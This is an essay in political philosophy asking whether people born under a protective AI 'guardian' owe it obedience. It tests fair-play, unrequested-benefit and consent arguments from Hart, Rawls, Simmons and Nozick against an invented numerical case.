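# Do descendants owe obedience to a protective order they inherited? Fair play, unrequested benefits and tacit consent

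## What is being asked, and the case used to test it

Political obligation is a moral duty to obey the rules of the order one lives under because they are its rules. The philosopher T. H. Green apparently coined the phrase in lectures at Oxford in 1879–80, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* (2007) traces the problem back to Sophocles' *Antigone*, first performed around 440 BCE. Most of the literature is about states. Philosophers ask whether the citizens of a reasonably just country have a moral duty to obey its laws and, if so, where the duty comes from. They have proposed many sources, but none has won general agreement. Some philosophers now hold that there is no general duty to obey, even in decent countries.

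The same question can arise about an order that is not a state. Suppose one generation, the founders, sets up an artificial intelligence, the guardian, that protects everyone against global catastrophe and issues rules for everyone to follow. The people later born under it, the descendants, never chose the guardian but are safer because of it. Someone may tell them that they have a duty to obey it because it keeps them safe. Judging that claim requires a fairly precise account of what the duty would be.

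### What the duty would be

The duty to obey would be a moral one, so it would bind a descendant regardless of what she wanted. It would also be content-independent, meaning it would hold, within limits, whatever a particular rule required. If the guardian forbade an experiment, the ban would give her a reason not to run it, whatever she thought of the ban's merits.

Content-independence is the demanding part. Many rules forbid things that are wrong anyway, and we don't need a theory of political obligation to explain why a descendant should not create a plague. But law also covers morally innocent conduct, where, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation*, only political obligation could make a breach wrong. Harmless breaches are therefore the revealing cases. If a chemist has a duty to obey, she has it even when she correctly believes that her forbidden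 experiment endangers nobody.

The duty is pro tanto, meaning that it is a real duty but stronger reasons can outweigh it. Philosophers disagree about how the weighing works. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz thinks that law aims to exclude some considerations altogether, while others treat a legal requirement as one weighty reason among others. Neither view makes the duty absolute, so a descendant who breaks a rule to save a life does not thereby show that she had no duty to obey it.

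It is also general, covering all the rules and everyone who lives under them. Raz doubts that any real state has authority of this kind. In his view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, a legal system may have authority over some people on some matters and lack it elsewhere. Similarly, a descendant might have a duty to respect the guardian's ban on pathogen research but no duty to respect some other ban.

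Finally, people usually think of the duty as owed to someone, ordinarily their own political community. Under a guardian it is less obvious who that would be. The candidates include the founders (who are dead), the guardian itself, the other descendants who keep the rules, and everyone alive. The choice matters because an argument based on a gift implies a duty to the giver, while one based on fairness implies a duty to the people who carried the burden.

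Not everyone accepts this list of features. George Klosko, one of the main defenders of a duty based on fairness, wants to drop content-independence. Laura Valentini keeps it and argues that consent, unlike fairness, can produce a content-independent duty. If she is right, a successful fairness argument would establish something less than a duty to obey the guardian.

### Four things that are easy to mistake for it

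Many good reasons for going along with the guardian are not reasons to obey it in this sense. The most obvious is prudence, as when a descendant complies because the guardian would catch her if she didn't, or because she likes being safe and would rather not change the arrangement. Such reasons can be strong, but they disappear whenever she can break a rule safely and unnoticed.

Another duty is not to wreck the protection. Someone who disabled the guardian would expose everyone else to the catastrophes it prevents, which is wrong for roughly the same reason that poisoning a reservoir is wrong. We don't need a theory of obedience to explain this duty. But it doesn't forbid most disobedience, which would leave the guardian intact, as the chemist's safe experiment would.

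A descendant might also have a duty to contribute to the cost of the protection. This is closer to a duty to obey, but she could pay her full share of the guardian's upkeep and still ignore its research rules. Obedience is one form her contribution might take, but a further argument is needed to show that she owes it in that form.

The last of the four is the guardian's right to enforce its rules, which falls under legitimacy, the moral right of an order to make and enforce rules. A bystander may take the car keys from a drunk driver even though the driver has no general duty to obey the bystander. In the same way, the guardian could be justified in stopping a dangerous experiment even if the experimenter did not owe it obedience. The anarchist philosopher Robert Paul Wolff, however, defined authority as a right to command together with a right to be obeyed, so for him neither exists without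 the other. The guardian's superior competence does not establish either right. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), a paper on rule by superintelligent systems, lists the mistake of thinking that it does as the "expert/boss fallacy", a name it borrows from the political philosopher David Estlund.

### Socrates and the Laws of Athens

Plato's short dialogue *Crito* contains nearly all the main arguments for a duty to obey. In 399 BCE an Athenian jury condemned Socrates to death for impiety and corrupting the young. His friend Crito had the money and the men ready to get him out of prison. In the dialogue, Socrates refuses to escape and explains why by imagining that the Laws of Athens have come to question him.

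The Laws' longest argument is that Socrates agreed to obey them. They say that any Athenian who comes of age and dislikes the city may leave with his goods, and that whoever stays has entered into an implied contract to do as they command. Socrates had seventy years to think it over. He left the city once for the games at the Isthmus and otherwise only on military service, he raised his children in Athens, and at his trial he could have proposed banishment but did not. The later argument from tacit consent, which Locke gave its classic form and Hume attacked, descends from this one.

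The Laws also appeal to what Socrates has received from them. They regulated his parents' marriage and directed his father to educate him, so they call him their child and slave, and say he has no more right to strike back at them than a son has to strike his father. Third, they ask whether a city can survive if private individuals set aside the verdicts of its courts.

The remaining argument, fairness to fellow citizens, is the most relevant to the guardian, but Plato developed it least. Before the Laws appear, Socrates asks whether by leaving he would wrong those whom he ought least to wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as an early appeal to fair play, with Socrates as a would-be free rider, someone who enjoys what others' sacrifices produce without doing a fair share. That seems a lot to read into one question. The Laws later charge a disobedient citizen with defying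 his parents, defying his educators and breaking his agreement, but not with wronging the other Athenians, who obeyed when it was burdensome.

The others change when applied to the guardian. Socrates could have moved to Thessaly if he disliked Athens, but a guardian that protects the whole planet may leave descendants nowhere to go. The Laws also gave him the choice of obeying them or persuading them that they were wrong, and whether descendants could persuade a guardian would depend on how the founders built it. One man's escape would hardly have brought Athens down, so the argument from consequences has to assume that many people might do the same and that this would matter.

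### The test case

This case is hypothetical and its numbers are invented. Without the guardian, a descendant faces a 20 in 100 chance of dying in a global catastrophe at some point in her life. With it, the chance is 1 in 100. The guardian's rules cost her 4 per cent of her lifetime income and forbid some kinds of research. To compare the benefit with the cost, this report treats avoiding one percentage point of risk as worth one per cent of lifetime income. Real people would not trade at a flat rate, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.

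The guardian then gives her 19 points of safety, worth 19 per cent of her lifetime income, and takes 4. She gains 15 points, before subtracting whatever she loses from the research ban. The numbers are chosen to favour the guardian, because if a net benefit this large creates no duty to obey, it is hard to see how a smaller one would. The argument assumes that she gains. The claim to be tested is that receiving the 19 points, which she gets whether or not she does her part, gives her a duty to obey.

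The case has two versions. In the self-sufficient version, protection continues even if most people ignore the rules, because the guardian finds and stops the dangerous projects by itself. The rules in this version might be a safety margin the founders wanted, or a leftover from a time when the guardian was weaker. In the shared-restraint version, protection fails unless nearly everyone keeps the rules. Perhaps the guardian can intercept a handful of dangerous projects at once but not ten thousand, or it cannot run without the money.

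The table gives a descendant's net gain over having no guardian, in per cent of lifetime income. It leaves out the cost of the research ban, and it assumes that a single breach has no noticeable effect on anyone's risk.

| | Everyone complies | She alone ignores the rules | Nearly everyone, including her, ignores the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-sufficient version | 15 | 19 | 19 |
| Shared-restraint version | 15 | 19 | 0 |

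The first two columns are identical. A lone rule-breaker keeps her 4 per cent and stays safe under either guardian. The last column differs. Under shared restraint, general disobedience brings the old risk back, so the people who comply produce the safety she enjoys and have something to complain about when she does not join in. Under a self-sufficient guardian, general disobedience would leave everyone 4 per cent better off than general compliance. Her neighbours' restraint may be sincere and burdensome, but it does not keep her alive, so it is much harder to argue that she is living off their sacrifices.

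### Who has discussed such an AI

No system like the guardian exists, but several writers have described something close to it. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) introduced the term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. He suggests that a friendly superintelligent machine could be a singleton, and that people might scarcely notice it in daily life while it enforced the background conditions that guarantee their security. This is close to the self-sufficient version. He also points out that a bad singleton would have no rival states that could overtake it, intervene, or take in people who wanted to leave.

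The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) makes the most explicit proposal in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* He imagines a system somewhat more intelligent than humans, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a large force of robots. It would prevent the development of technologies that threatened its ability to do its job. He means it to be temporary, with a mandate to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, but that is still seven or eight generations, most of whom would have had no part in the decision. Goertzel compares the system to government, which he finds offensive but necessary. This is an argument for building the system, and a separate argument would be needed to show that people born under it must obey.

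Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, come nearer to the shared-restraint version. They consider that advanced AI might lead to the discovery of a cheap and easily built means of destroying humanity, and suggest that containing it could require extreme forms of global agreement, surveillance and restraint. They want the option of drastic stabilising measures, including a singleton, if nothing milder would avert catastrophe. They also argue that a girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI should, in fairness, share in its benefits because she would share the risk from its creation. Her claim on others comes from a risk she didn't request, whereas the question for the descendants is whether safety they didn't request gives others a claim on them.

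More recent work explains how the founders' rules could last. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes an AI whose goal is to enforce a constitution. Copies of it are stored in several places, and the original is reloaded from time to time to check that its successors have not drifted. It would be as if Americans could ask Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means and had to accept their answer. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) raises the possibility of AI-enforced treaties that persist even after both parties regret them. Human institutions usually soften as later generations reinterpret them, but descendants living under such a guardian could not count on that.

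### The order of the tests

Arguments that descendants owe obedience usually start from the safety they enjoy. The principle of fair play, which H. L. A. Hart and John Rawls developed in the twentieth century, addresses that situation. It holds that those who benefit from a cooperative scheme owe it to the others who bear its burdens to take on a fair share. The principle applies only where there is a cooperative scheme, so the first question is whether people's compliance helps produce the protection or the guardian produces it alone.

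Even if compliance does produce the benefit, the descendants never asked for it. This raises the questions of whether an unrequested benefit can bind, what would count as accepting it, and whether a benefit as indispensable as staying alive binds even those who never accepted it. If it does, the size of the debt still depends on the baseline, the situation with which life under the guardian is compared. A debt that 4 per cent of income would discharge falls far short of a duty to obey every rule.

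Two other arguments do not rely on cooperation, so they could hold even if the fairness argument failed at the start. One is that descendants inherit a debt for the founders' sacrifices. The other is that descendants consent to the guardian by living under it. It makes sense to ask what reasons remain without any debt or agreement only after testing these arguments too. Natural duties, which people have without doing anything to acquire them, may still give a descendant strong reasons to leave the guardian alone and often to do as it directs. It is much less clear that they give the chemist any reason to abandon her harmless experiment.

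## Is the protection produced by people's cooperation?

A. John Simmons, in *The Principle of Fair Play* (1979), finds the first concise statement of the principle in H. L. A. Hart's article "Are There Any Natural Rights?" (1955). Hart wanted to explain how people come to have special claims on one another. He thought philosophers had wrongly tried to explain political obligation through the familiar sources of such claims, promising and consenting, and he proposed another, "mutuality of restrictions". On his account, when people run a joint enterprise by rules that limit their liberty, those who have followed the rules have a right to "a similar submission" from anyone who has benefited as a result, even if the beneficiaries never promised anything.

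Finley (2021), in *The Principle of Fairness and Natural Duties*, gives the example of four friends who get running water from a trench, which they keep clear by dredging it from time to time. If one of them stops dredging but goes on using the water, the other three have a complaint against him.

John Rawls gave a fuller version in "Legal Obligation and the Duty of Fair Play" (1964). He supposes a just scheme of social cooperation that benefits everyone in it, but only if all or nearly all of them cooperate. Each person must give up something to cooperate, if only some liberty, and someone who knows the others will carry on can still gain without doing her part. Under these conditions, a person who has accepted the benefits has a duty of fair play to do her part. As *Rawls, Fair Play and Legal Obligation* (2011) explains, Rawls took the moral obligation to obey the law to be a special case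 of this duty, though he later gave up that claim for citizens generally.

Together the two statements set several conditions. There must be a joint enterprise, which can be of almost any size. Simmons thinks Hart and Rawls meant to cover everything from a tenants' campaign to improve their building to a whole political community keeping order. Taking part must restrict people's liberty. Hart adds that the restrictions must follow rules, which Simmons doubts, since an enterprise could share burdens fairly without fixing rules beforehand. The guardian has rules in any case. The enterprise must also be mutually beneficial, as Rawls says outright and Hart seems to assume. Finally, people must be able to enjoy the benefit without doing their part, because otherwise nobody could free ride.

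Rawls's remaining requirements are that the scheme be just and that the person accept its benefits rather than merely receive them. Acceptance is a serious problem for people born under a guardian, as is Robert Nozick's objection that nobody should be able to create debts by handing out benefits. But neither problem matters unless there is a cooperative scheme.

### Who can demand compliance

Hart allows that the rules may give officials authority to enforce obedience, but he holds that the moral obligation to obey is owed to the cooperating members of the society, who have the matching right. A tax inspector may collect the money, but a tax evader is unfair to the people who paid. *What's Fairness Got to do with Obeying the Law?* explains that on a gratitude account, citizens would instead be indebted to the state itself.

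The same reasoning applies if a guardian replaces the officials. The guardian may catch a descendant who breaks a rule, but if she has treated anyone unfairly, it is the people who kept the rule. People who ignore the rules themselves have no claim to her obedience, because Hart gives that right to those who have submitted. And since people can normally waive their own rights, the descendants could release one another from a rule they had all come to think pointless. The guardian might still enforce it, but fair play would no longer give anyone a duty to comply.

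### Free riding that harms nobody

If one descendant ignores the rules of the shared-restraint guardian while everyone else keeps them, her neighbours are as safe as before and she is 4 per cent richer. It is hard to explain what she did wrong by appealing to consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, under the principle of fair play, a free rider acts wrongly even if the shirking does not directly threaten the enterprise.

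The reason is that her neighbours' compliance keeps her safe, but she does not accept the burden that each of them accepts. She could comply too and be just as safe. She can avoid the burden and stay safe only as long as most people do not do the same. She may say that her breach makes no difference, but every one of her neighbours could say that, and they comply anyway.

Hart's own explanation is about liberty. He argued that if people have any moral rights, they have at least one natural right, the equal right to be free. Course notes from Pomona College apply this to fair play. Some people give up part of their freedom to produce goods that everyone can enjoy, and restricting the others in the same way restores equal freedom. If the descendant disobeys, she has more liberty than her neighbours and benefits from the limits on theirs. They can object to that even if her disobedience does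 them no harm.

Not everyone thinks such a weak complaint is enough. M. B. E. Smith argued in 1973 that failing to cooperate is unfair only if it denies someone else benefits within the scheme. In his 2013 restatement of the principle, which Finley takes as a starting point, Richard Arneson gives cooperators their right "at least when" a failure to cooperate imposes costs on them, which leaves open whether they have that right when it imposes none.

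The trench easily meets Arneson's condition, because when one of the four friends stops dredging, each of the others has a third more to do. But if eight billion people shared the upkeep of a guardian equally and one stopped contributing, each other person's share would rise by only about one part in eight billion, which is technically a burden but hard to base much of a grievance on.

### The lawn-watering ban

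Simmons answers Smith with an example that also removes one of Rawls's conditions. A community forbids its members to water their lawns in the evening in order to preserve water pressure, even though half of them could do so without lowering it. Simmons concedes that the plan is inefficient, but he thinks that a member who waters his lawn while the others hold back is no more justified than he would be if a few sprinklers were enough to spoil the supply, because either way he takes advantage of people who are acting in good faith.

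If this is right, Rawls should not have required that the advantages depend on nearly everyone's cooperation. Simmons grants that free riding is more dangerous when they do, and perhaps worse for that reason, but he treats the danger as separate from the unfairness. Sensible founders would design the guardian to tolerate some rule-breaking, because one that failed as soon as one person in a hundred broke a rule would not protect anyone for long. On Simmons's view, the duty would still hold even if the guardian could tolerate 30 per cent of people breaking the rules.

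Someone might not share the intuition behind this example. The man with the sprinkler could say that the ban is silly and that half the members should water on even dates and the other half on odd ones. That would be a good proposal for the next meeting, but it also shows why he is wrong to water in the meantime. Only half the members can water in the evening at once, and he is taking for himself something that a better rule would divide among all of them.

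### Testing the two versions

In the shared-restraint version, people's compliance clearly helps produce the benefit. The philosopher Stichter describes ordinary laws similarly. A law protecting free speech or religion burdens people by requiring them not to interfere with one another, and their restraint gives each of them the benefit of non-interference. Descendants who stay out of dangerous research likewise protect one another through their restraint.

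The lawn-watering ban in Simmons's community can tolerate some violations, but the water pressure would fall if nobody held back, whereas everyone's risk under the self-sufficient guardian would stay at 1 in 100. Any number of people can safely ignore the guardian's rules, so a descendant who ignores them takes nothing that she ought to have shared. Nobody has Hart's right here, because it belongs to people whose submission has benefited others, and submitting to this guardian has benefited nobody.

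George Klosko's definition of a public good leads to the same result. In *Presumptive Benefit, Fairness, and Political Obligation*, he defines such goods as nonexcludable and dependent on the cooperation of large numbers of people. Protection by a self-sufficient guardian is nonexcludable but does not depend on that cooperation.

A defender could reply that compliance contributes to the protection even here. As long as people keep the rules, few start dangerous projects and the guardian has little to intercept, so on an ordinary day human restraint prevents the catastrophe. This may be true, but the guardian would have prevented it anyway. If a neighbour shovels the snow off a shared path an hour before an automatic heater would have melted it, the people who use the path later that day are no better off for his work, and it is difficult to see what they owe him.

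More plausibly, the rules add a small margin of safety. Suppose that if everyone ignored them, the risk would rise from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100. Compliance then produces one point of safety, worth 1 per cent of lifetime income, and costs each person 4 per cent. General compliance would leave people 3 per cent worse off than general disobedience, so the scheme would not be mutually beneficial. Only the safety that compliance adds counts for fair play, and people would have 18 of their 19 points of safety without the rules. At the rate of exchange used in the test case, compliance has to add more than 4 points before the scheme is worth its cost.

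The chemist whose forbidden experiment really is safe raises a problem for the shared-restraint version. Watering one lawn is harmless only because the neighbours aren't watering theirs, but her experiment would be harmless whatever anyone else did. Even if every chemist with an equally safe experiment ran it, nobody would be in more danger. Her restraint therefore does not help keep people alive, and it is doubtful that fairness requires it.

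The answer changes if the guardian has to inspect an experiment to find out whether it is dangerous. It can inspect only so many at a time, so it might miss a deadly experiment among ten thousand safe ones. Other chemists would then be giving up their own safe experiments to spare the guardian's limited capacity, while she used some of it up. She would be in the same position as the man with the sprinkler. So fair play can require people to follow a rule even in a harmless case, but only if exempting all the harmless cases would damage the protection.

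### Could the guardian be a fellow cooperator?

Hart's account does not support the claim that the descendants owe their compliance to the self-sufficient guardian, even though the machine produces the safety by itself. His right belongs to people who have submitted to restrictions on their liberty, and Rawls likewise supposes that cooperation requires some sacrifice from each person. A guardian with no interests gives up nothing by working through the night. The founders' rules constrain it roughly as a setting constrains a thermostat, so it has not surrendered any liberty for the sake of the others.

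Finley argues that the principle of fairness applies to some artificial agents, such as governments and corporations, and in doing so he considers whether a state can have a well-being of its own. His argument might allow for a guardian that could fare better or worse. But Finley aims to widen the range of agents who can have obligations of fairness, and showing that a guardian had such obligations would not show that it had sacrificed anything for anyone. Governments and corporations also act through people who bear burdens, whereas a guardian might not.

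Even if the guardian did bear real burdens, it would be one cooperator among billions, with the same kind of claim on a descendant as any neighbour who kept the rules. A police officer who pays her taxes can complain about a tax evader, but she does so as a taxpayer, and her complaint does not give her a right to issue commands. If the guardian bore all the burdens and the descendants none, the safety would be more like a gift, and the natural argument would be from gratitude.

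### Is any political order a cooperative scheme?

The shared-restraint guardian has so far met the conditions. But Simmons denies that even ordinary states are cooperative schemes in the relevant sense, which he thinks requires people to be conscious of cooperating and to share a plan or purpose. In his view, few citizens can honestly say that they regard their political lives as working together and making sacrifices for the common good. He thinks they tend to see public order as something they buy from a central authority with their taxes. He accepts that any society under public rules is a cooperative venture in a looser sense. But the principle of fair play gets its plausibility from cases like the neighbourhood association, and he doubts that it remains plausible when cooperation is understood so loosely.

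The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Simmons argued in a 2001 book that modern political societies are too large and impersonal to count as cooperative schemes. Size by itself seems a weak reason, since the lawn-watering ban would be no less binding in a community of two million than in one of two hundred. But size can weaken the attitudes that Simmons thinks cooperation requires. Finley quotes the book's description of these attitudes, in which people deliberately make sacrifices for mutually beneficial goals and rely on others to do the same. They have good grounds for this reliance because they share goals and understandings. According to the University of Toronto's *Arneson handout* (2011), if people lack cooperative intentions, their actions don't create obligations just by happening to benefit others.

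Defenders of fair play can reply that a large scheme still involves sacrifices. Klosko (2025), in *Fair Play and Discretionary Response*, applies the principle to what he calls collective schemes, which are far too big for the participants to be friends. His example is Alicia, who lives in a country that its armed forces defend well and must begin two years of military service when she turns 18. She has never met most of the soldiers who served before her. Some of them presumably served grudgingly, but each gave up two years, and she is safer as a result.

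Finley goes further and argues that the requirement of cooperation can be dropped from the principle. This would help the case for obeying the shared-restraint guardian, whose subjects may feel no common purpose, but it would not obviously help the case for obeying the self-sufficient one. If machines instead of conscripts defended Alicia's country, nobody would have given up two years for her, and relaxing the demands on people's motives would not change that.

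Whether the descendants could meet Simmons's stricter standard might depend on what they knew. If they learned at school that the protection lasts only while nine people in ten keep the rules, and could look up each year's compliance rate, their restraint could be deliberate and they would have grounds for relying on one another. If the guardian's workings were secret, they would probably think of safety as a service supplied from outside, much as Simmons says citizens now think of public order.

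### Obedience and mere compliance

Even if people's conduct produces the benefit, their cooperation may not. Philosophers usually distinguish obeying the law from merely complying with it. As *Breaking the Law Under Competitive Pressure* explains, people obey a law only if they do what it requires at least partly because the law requires it. Someone who drives slowly because her car is old complies with the speed limit without obeying it.

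Durning (2003), as summarised by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compares the benefits people would get if others obeyed with those they would get if others merely complied. If the benefits are the same, we have no reason to think that true cooperation produces them, and so no reason to think that the recipients have a fair-play obligation to obey.

The encyclopedia responds by questioning whether a polity could survive if its members saw one another only as buyers of government services who comply under threat of coercion. This doubt is reasonable for states, because the police can watch only a small part of what people do, but it is a much weaker reply when made on behalf of a guardian. Goertzel's AI nanny, with its worldwide surveillance and army of robots, might keep a thoroughly unwilling population in line for centuries.

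A better reply is that a burden counts even if a person bears it unwillingly. A conscript who serves only to stay out of prison still loses two years, and other people are still safer as a result. It would be strange to tell him that he has no complaint against someone who bribed a doctor to avoid the draft, just because he served unwillingly himself. Hart's wording requires that people have submitted to the restrictions, but not that they did so from any particular motive.

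Durning's comparison suggests a limit on what fairness could demand. Hart's right is a right to similar submission, so if the other descendants have given only outward compliance, a descendant owes them at most outward compliance. She need not also respect the guardian's authority or treat its commands as reasons in themselves.

### The rule of law as a cooperative practice

Richard Dagger's *Playing Fair* (2018) defends a general obligation to obey the law based on fair play. Its chapter *Political Obligation as Fair Play* makes respect for the rule of law integral to the theory and answers six objections to it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the argument, the principle of fair play applies to a political society if its members can reasonably see it as a joint undertaking that benefits them all. Such a society needs the rule of law, which its members maintain mainly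 by obeying the law, so obedience is the main way they do their part.

The word "reasonably" matters because Simmons relies on how citizens in fact see their government, and they can be mistaken about how public order comes about. Someone may think that he is simply buying it with his taxes, but if it would break down without the restraint of millions of other people, he is benefiting from their restraint whether or not he has noticed. Dagger has also described the political order as a "meta-cooperative practice", roughly one that makes room for the firms, clubs and neighbourhood schemes in which people cooperate more visibly. This partly answers Simmons's point that politics doesn't feel like a neighbourhood association.

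Nobody chooses to join, but that does not settle the matter either. Rawls concedes in *A Theory of Justice* that no society is literally a voluntary scheme, because each person is born into one. Descendants born under a guardian would not be unusual in this respect. Rawls thinks a society can still come close to being a voluntary scheme if it satisfies principles that free and equal people would agree to under fair conditions.

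In Dagger's polity, people keep the rule of law going by obeying the law. A self-sufficient guardian would keep it going alone, and could do so very consistently, with clear rules that applied to everyone. A descendant who thought her compliance contributed to this would be factually mistaken, though she would be right under a shared-restraint guardian.

Even then, the arrangement would differ from the states Dagger has in mind. Simmons holds that only reasonably democratic communities are candidates for a fair-play account, because we can see political life as a voluntary cooperative venture only in them. Klosko also relies on democratic procedures to settle disagreements about benefits and burdens. If the founders had fixed the guardian's rules for good, the descendants would restrain themselves without deciding how to divide the burden or when it was no longer worth bearing. They might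 still owe this restraint to one another, as conscripts can owe it to their comrades not to desert an army they do not control, but it would be harder to describe the arrangement as their joint enterprise.

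## Can benefits nobody asked for create a debt?

Suppose the shared-restraint version is true, and descendants stay alive because billions of other people keep burdensome rules. Robert Nozick argues in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that benefits of this kind do not put anyone in debt. He worried about the principle of fair play because he held that people cannot gain new rights over others just by forming a group, so a government needs the consent of those it coerces. If a group could bind anyone it benefited and then enforce the obligation, it would not need their consent.

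### The public address system

Nozick imagines a neighbourhood where some residents find a public address system and decide to provide entertainment with it. They post a list that gives each person one day to play records, read the news and tell funny stories. One resident, who has 364 adult neighbours, finds her name on the list. For 138 days other people take their turns, and she sometimes opens her window to enjoy the music or chuckles at a story. Nozick thinks she surely has no obligation to give up her day when her turn comes.

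The example seems to satisfy Hart's principle as he worded it. The neighbours run a joint enterprise by rules, each gives up a day, and the listener benefits. If she still owes nothing, benefiting from other people's submission is not enough to bind her.

She could have avoided the benefit by keeping her window shut. Nozick adds a case in which the benefit is harder to escape. Each day a different person sweeps the whole street, and he asks whether someone who doesn't care much about clean streets must imagine dirt as she walks to avoid being a free rider. The guardian's protection is more like the swept street, since a descendant cannot decline it.

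### Why the listener might owe nothing

Nozick gives several reasons for letting the listener off, and some of them carry over to the guardian much better than others.

The simplest objection is that the broadcasts may not be worth a day of her time. Nozick says the principle of fairness must at least require that a person benefit more than she gives up by doing her share. He reads this strictly, counting what she gives up as the best other thing she could have done that day. If she would rather spend the day hiking than hear broadcasts all year, the condition is not met, however much she likes the music.

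The test case gives a descendant safety worth 19 per cent of lifetime income in return for payments of 4 per cent, so most people would meet even the strict condition. The research ban does not burden a baker, but a biologist who wanted to spend her life on a forbidden subject might value her loss at more than the remaining 15 per cent. Like the listener, she would then lose more than she gained.

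The listener's share may also be unfair. Perhaps the broadcasts are barely worth a day of her time, but her neighbours treasure them. Nozick asks why the person who gains least should contribute as much as everyone else. Simmons replies that a fair share need not be an equal one. If people owe in proportion to what they receive, the listener might owe an hour of broadcasting and the enthusiasts a day and a half each. That seems a good answer where people can divide the burden, but Simmons recognises that some schemes cannot distribute their burdens unequally. The guardian could charge a descendant who gains little 2 per cent of her income instead of 4, but it could hardly make a ban on an experiment apply to her only in part.

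She may also want a different scheme. In Nozick's example, she would like her neighbours to read the Talmud over the loudspeakers instead of philosophy, but they have ignored her. Since they won't switch, the existing broadcasts may be worth a day of her time, but she refuses to help because her cooperation would make them harder to change. A descendant might similarly think that human inspectors could provide the same safety with fewer bans, and that the guardian becomes harder to replace with every year that people generally comply.

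This objection is weaker when lives are at stake. If the listener refuses her turn, the neighbourhood has nothing to listen to for a day, but if enough descendants refuse to follow the rules of a shared-restraint guardian, the old risk returns while they argue about a replacement. Descendants can usually comply while they campaign for a different arrangement, just as the man with the sprinkler can propose a better watering rule at the next meeting. The objection regains some of its strength if the founders set up the arrangement so that descendants have no way to change it.

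In his most general argument, Nozick imagines someone who throws a book into your house and then takes money from you to pay for it. Nozick thinks the thrower may not do this, even if you have nothing better to spend the money on. The thrower's claim to payment is weaker still if he throws books for exercise, and it doesn't improve if he can't afford to continue unless people pay. A group of throwers has no more right to payment than one does. If people may not charge for unrequested benefits that were costly to provide, they certainly may not charge for benefits that cost them nothing.

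If this is right, the size of the benefit doesn't matter. The descendant's 19 points of safety could be worth everything she owns, and she would still owe nothing for them unless she had agreed beforehand. Someone who thinks fairness binds descendants can partly accept Nozick's other objections, perhaps by exempting the biologist or adjusting people's shares, but has to answer this one.

### Owing something and having to hand it over

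The book example mostly concerns taking money, but a person can owe money that nobody may take from her. Nozick himself says that an argument for an enforceable obligation must show first that the obligation exists and then that others may enforce it. Hart thought that if someone has a special obligation to you, you have a right to make him fulfil it. Nozick replies with the case of a cautious man who will promise to do something for you only if you first promise not to force him. Once you have both promised, he is obliged to do it, but you may not force him.

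By the same reasoning, the fact that it is wrong to grab money for a book does not prove that the person who received it owes nothing. If a neighbour clears the snow from your drive every winter while he does his own, he may not take money from your wallet, but many people would feel that they owed him something. The claim about descendants is mainly that they have a moral duty, so a defender could give up enforcement and keep the duty. But Nozick's case doesn't rest entirely on enforcement, because it still seems that the listener may stay at home even though nobody threatens to drag her to the microphone.

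The guardian's right to stop dangerous research does not depend on a duty to obey, but exercising it might require compensating the people it stops. Nozick allows people to forbid some risky activities for their own protection, but he thinks they must sometimes make up for the harm this does to those they restrict. His example is an epileptic whom others forbid to drive. The man might have driven all his life without hurting anyone, and in a society that depends on cars the ban seriously disadvantages him. The people who gain security from the ban must therefore make up the disadvantage, perhaps by paying for his taxis. Nozick calls this the principle of compensation.

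Not everyone stopped by a ban is owed compensation. You owe nothing to a man you stop from playing Russian roulette on you, or to a manufacturer who can't use his most profitable process because it is dangerous, but who has other profitable ones. Nozick first tries to separate these cases from those that call for compensation by asking whether the activity is a normal part of almost everyone's life. He admits that the answer depends on how one describes the activity, since Russian roulette is also a way of having fun. He then suggests asking how badly the ban disadvantages the person compared with the normal situation.

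On this view, the chemist would have no claim if she could move to other research that suited her nearly as well. If the ban took away the only work she could do, the people it made safer would owe her compensation. She resembles Nozick's example of an epileptic who would never have crashed. Nozick asks why this man should bear the full burden of other people's inability to tell that he is harmless. So the protection might put the protected people in debt to those whom the rules restrict most.

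### Is the listener only a bystander?

Simmons thinks the public address system is the wrong kind of example. The neighbours built the scheme up around the listener, who had no part in starting it and gave no sign of wanting to join. He therefore calls her an "innocent bystander" and reads Hart and Rawls as holding that only participants are bound. He compares her to the relatives of a person who joins a scheme that raises his income and starts sending them expensive presents. The relatives benefit from the scheme, but it would be absurd to tell them they must help run it. Nora Bell in 1978 and Richard Dagger in 1997 also objected that the public address system is the wrong kind of example.

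This reply saves the principle of fair play by accepting Nozick's conclusion about the listener. Simmons thinks it would be outrageous for a principle to bind everyone who benefited from a scheme, whatever their relation to it. The book argument therefore still applies to bystanders, and it matters a great deal whether descendants are among them.

In Simmons's sense, a person does not become a participant in a scheme just by living among the people who run it. Normally she must pledge her support, tacitly agree to the rules or take some active role once the scheme is running. By that standard descendants look like bystanders, perhaps more clearly than the listener does, since the founders set up the guardian before the descendants were born. But the listener has only listened, whereas most adult descendants will have kept the rules for years. Whether that is an active role probably depends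 on the circumstances. A woman who has never had the chance to break a rule has done little to join in, but one who has served as a safety inspector, or has scolded her neighbours for evading the rules, would have trouble claiming to be a bystander.

Simmons considers an objection on Nozick's behalf. Anything that makes a person a participant in a scheme, such as pledging support, seems to involve undertaking to do her part. If so, fair play binds only those who have already bound themselves, and it adds nothing to consent. Simmons replies that someone can become a participant merely by accepting the scheme's benefits, which need not amount to consenting to it. The defender must then show that people born under a guardian accept their safety rather than just receive it.

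### When the benefit is large

Another objection to Nozick's examples is that the goods in them are trivial: music, a clean street, mown lawns and books. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Klosko argues that merely receiving a benefit fails to create an obligation only when the benefit is trivial, and protection against catastrophe is among the least trivial goods.

For nearly everyone, this answers the objection that the benefit isn't worth the burden. The other objections can remain, because a descendant who gains enormously may still gain less than her neighbours and may still want a different protector. The effect on the argument about books is less clear. Suppose some homeowners build a flood barrier that also protects the house of a woman downstream. It saves her an expected $19,000, and afterwards they ask her for $4,000. Many people would think that she ought to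 pay, or at least that she would be mean not to.

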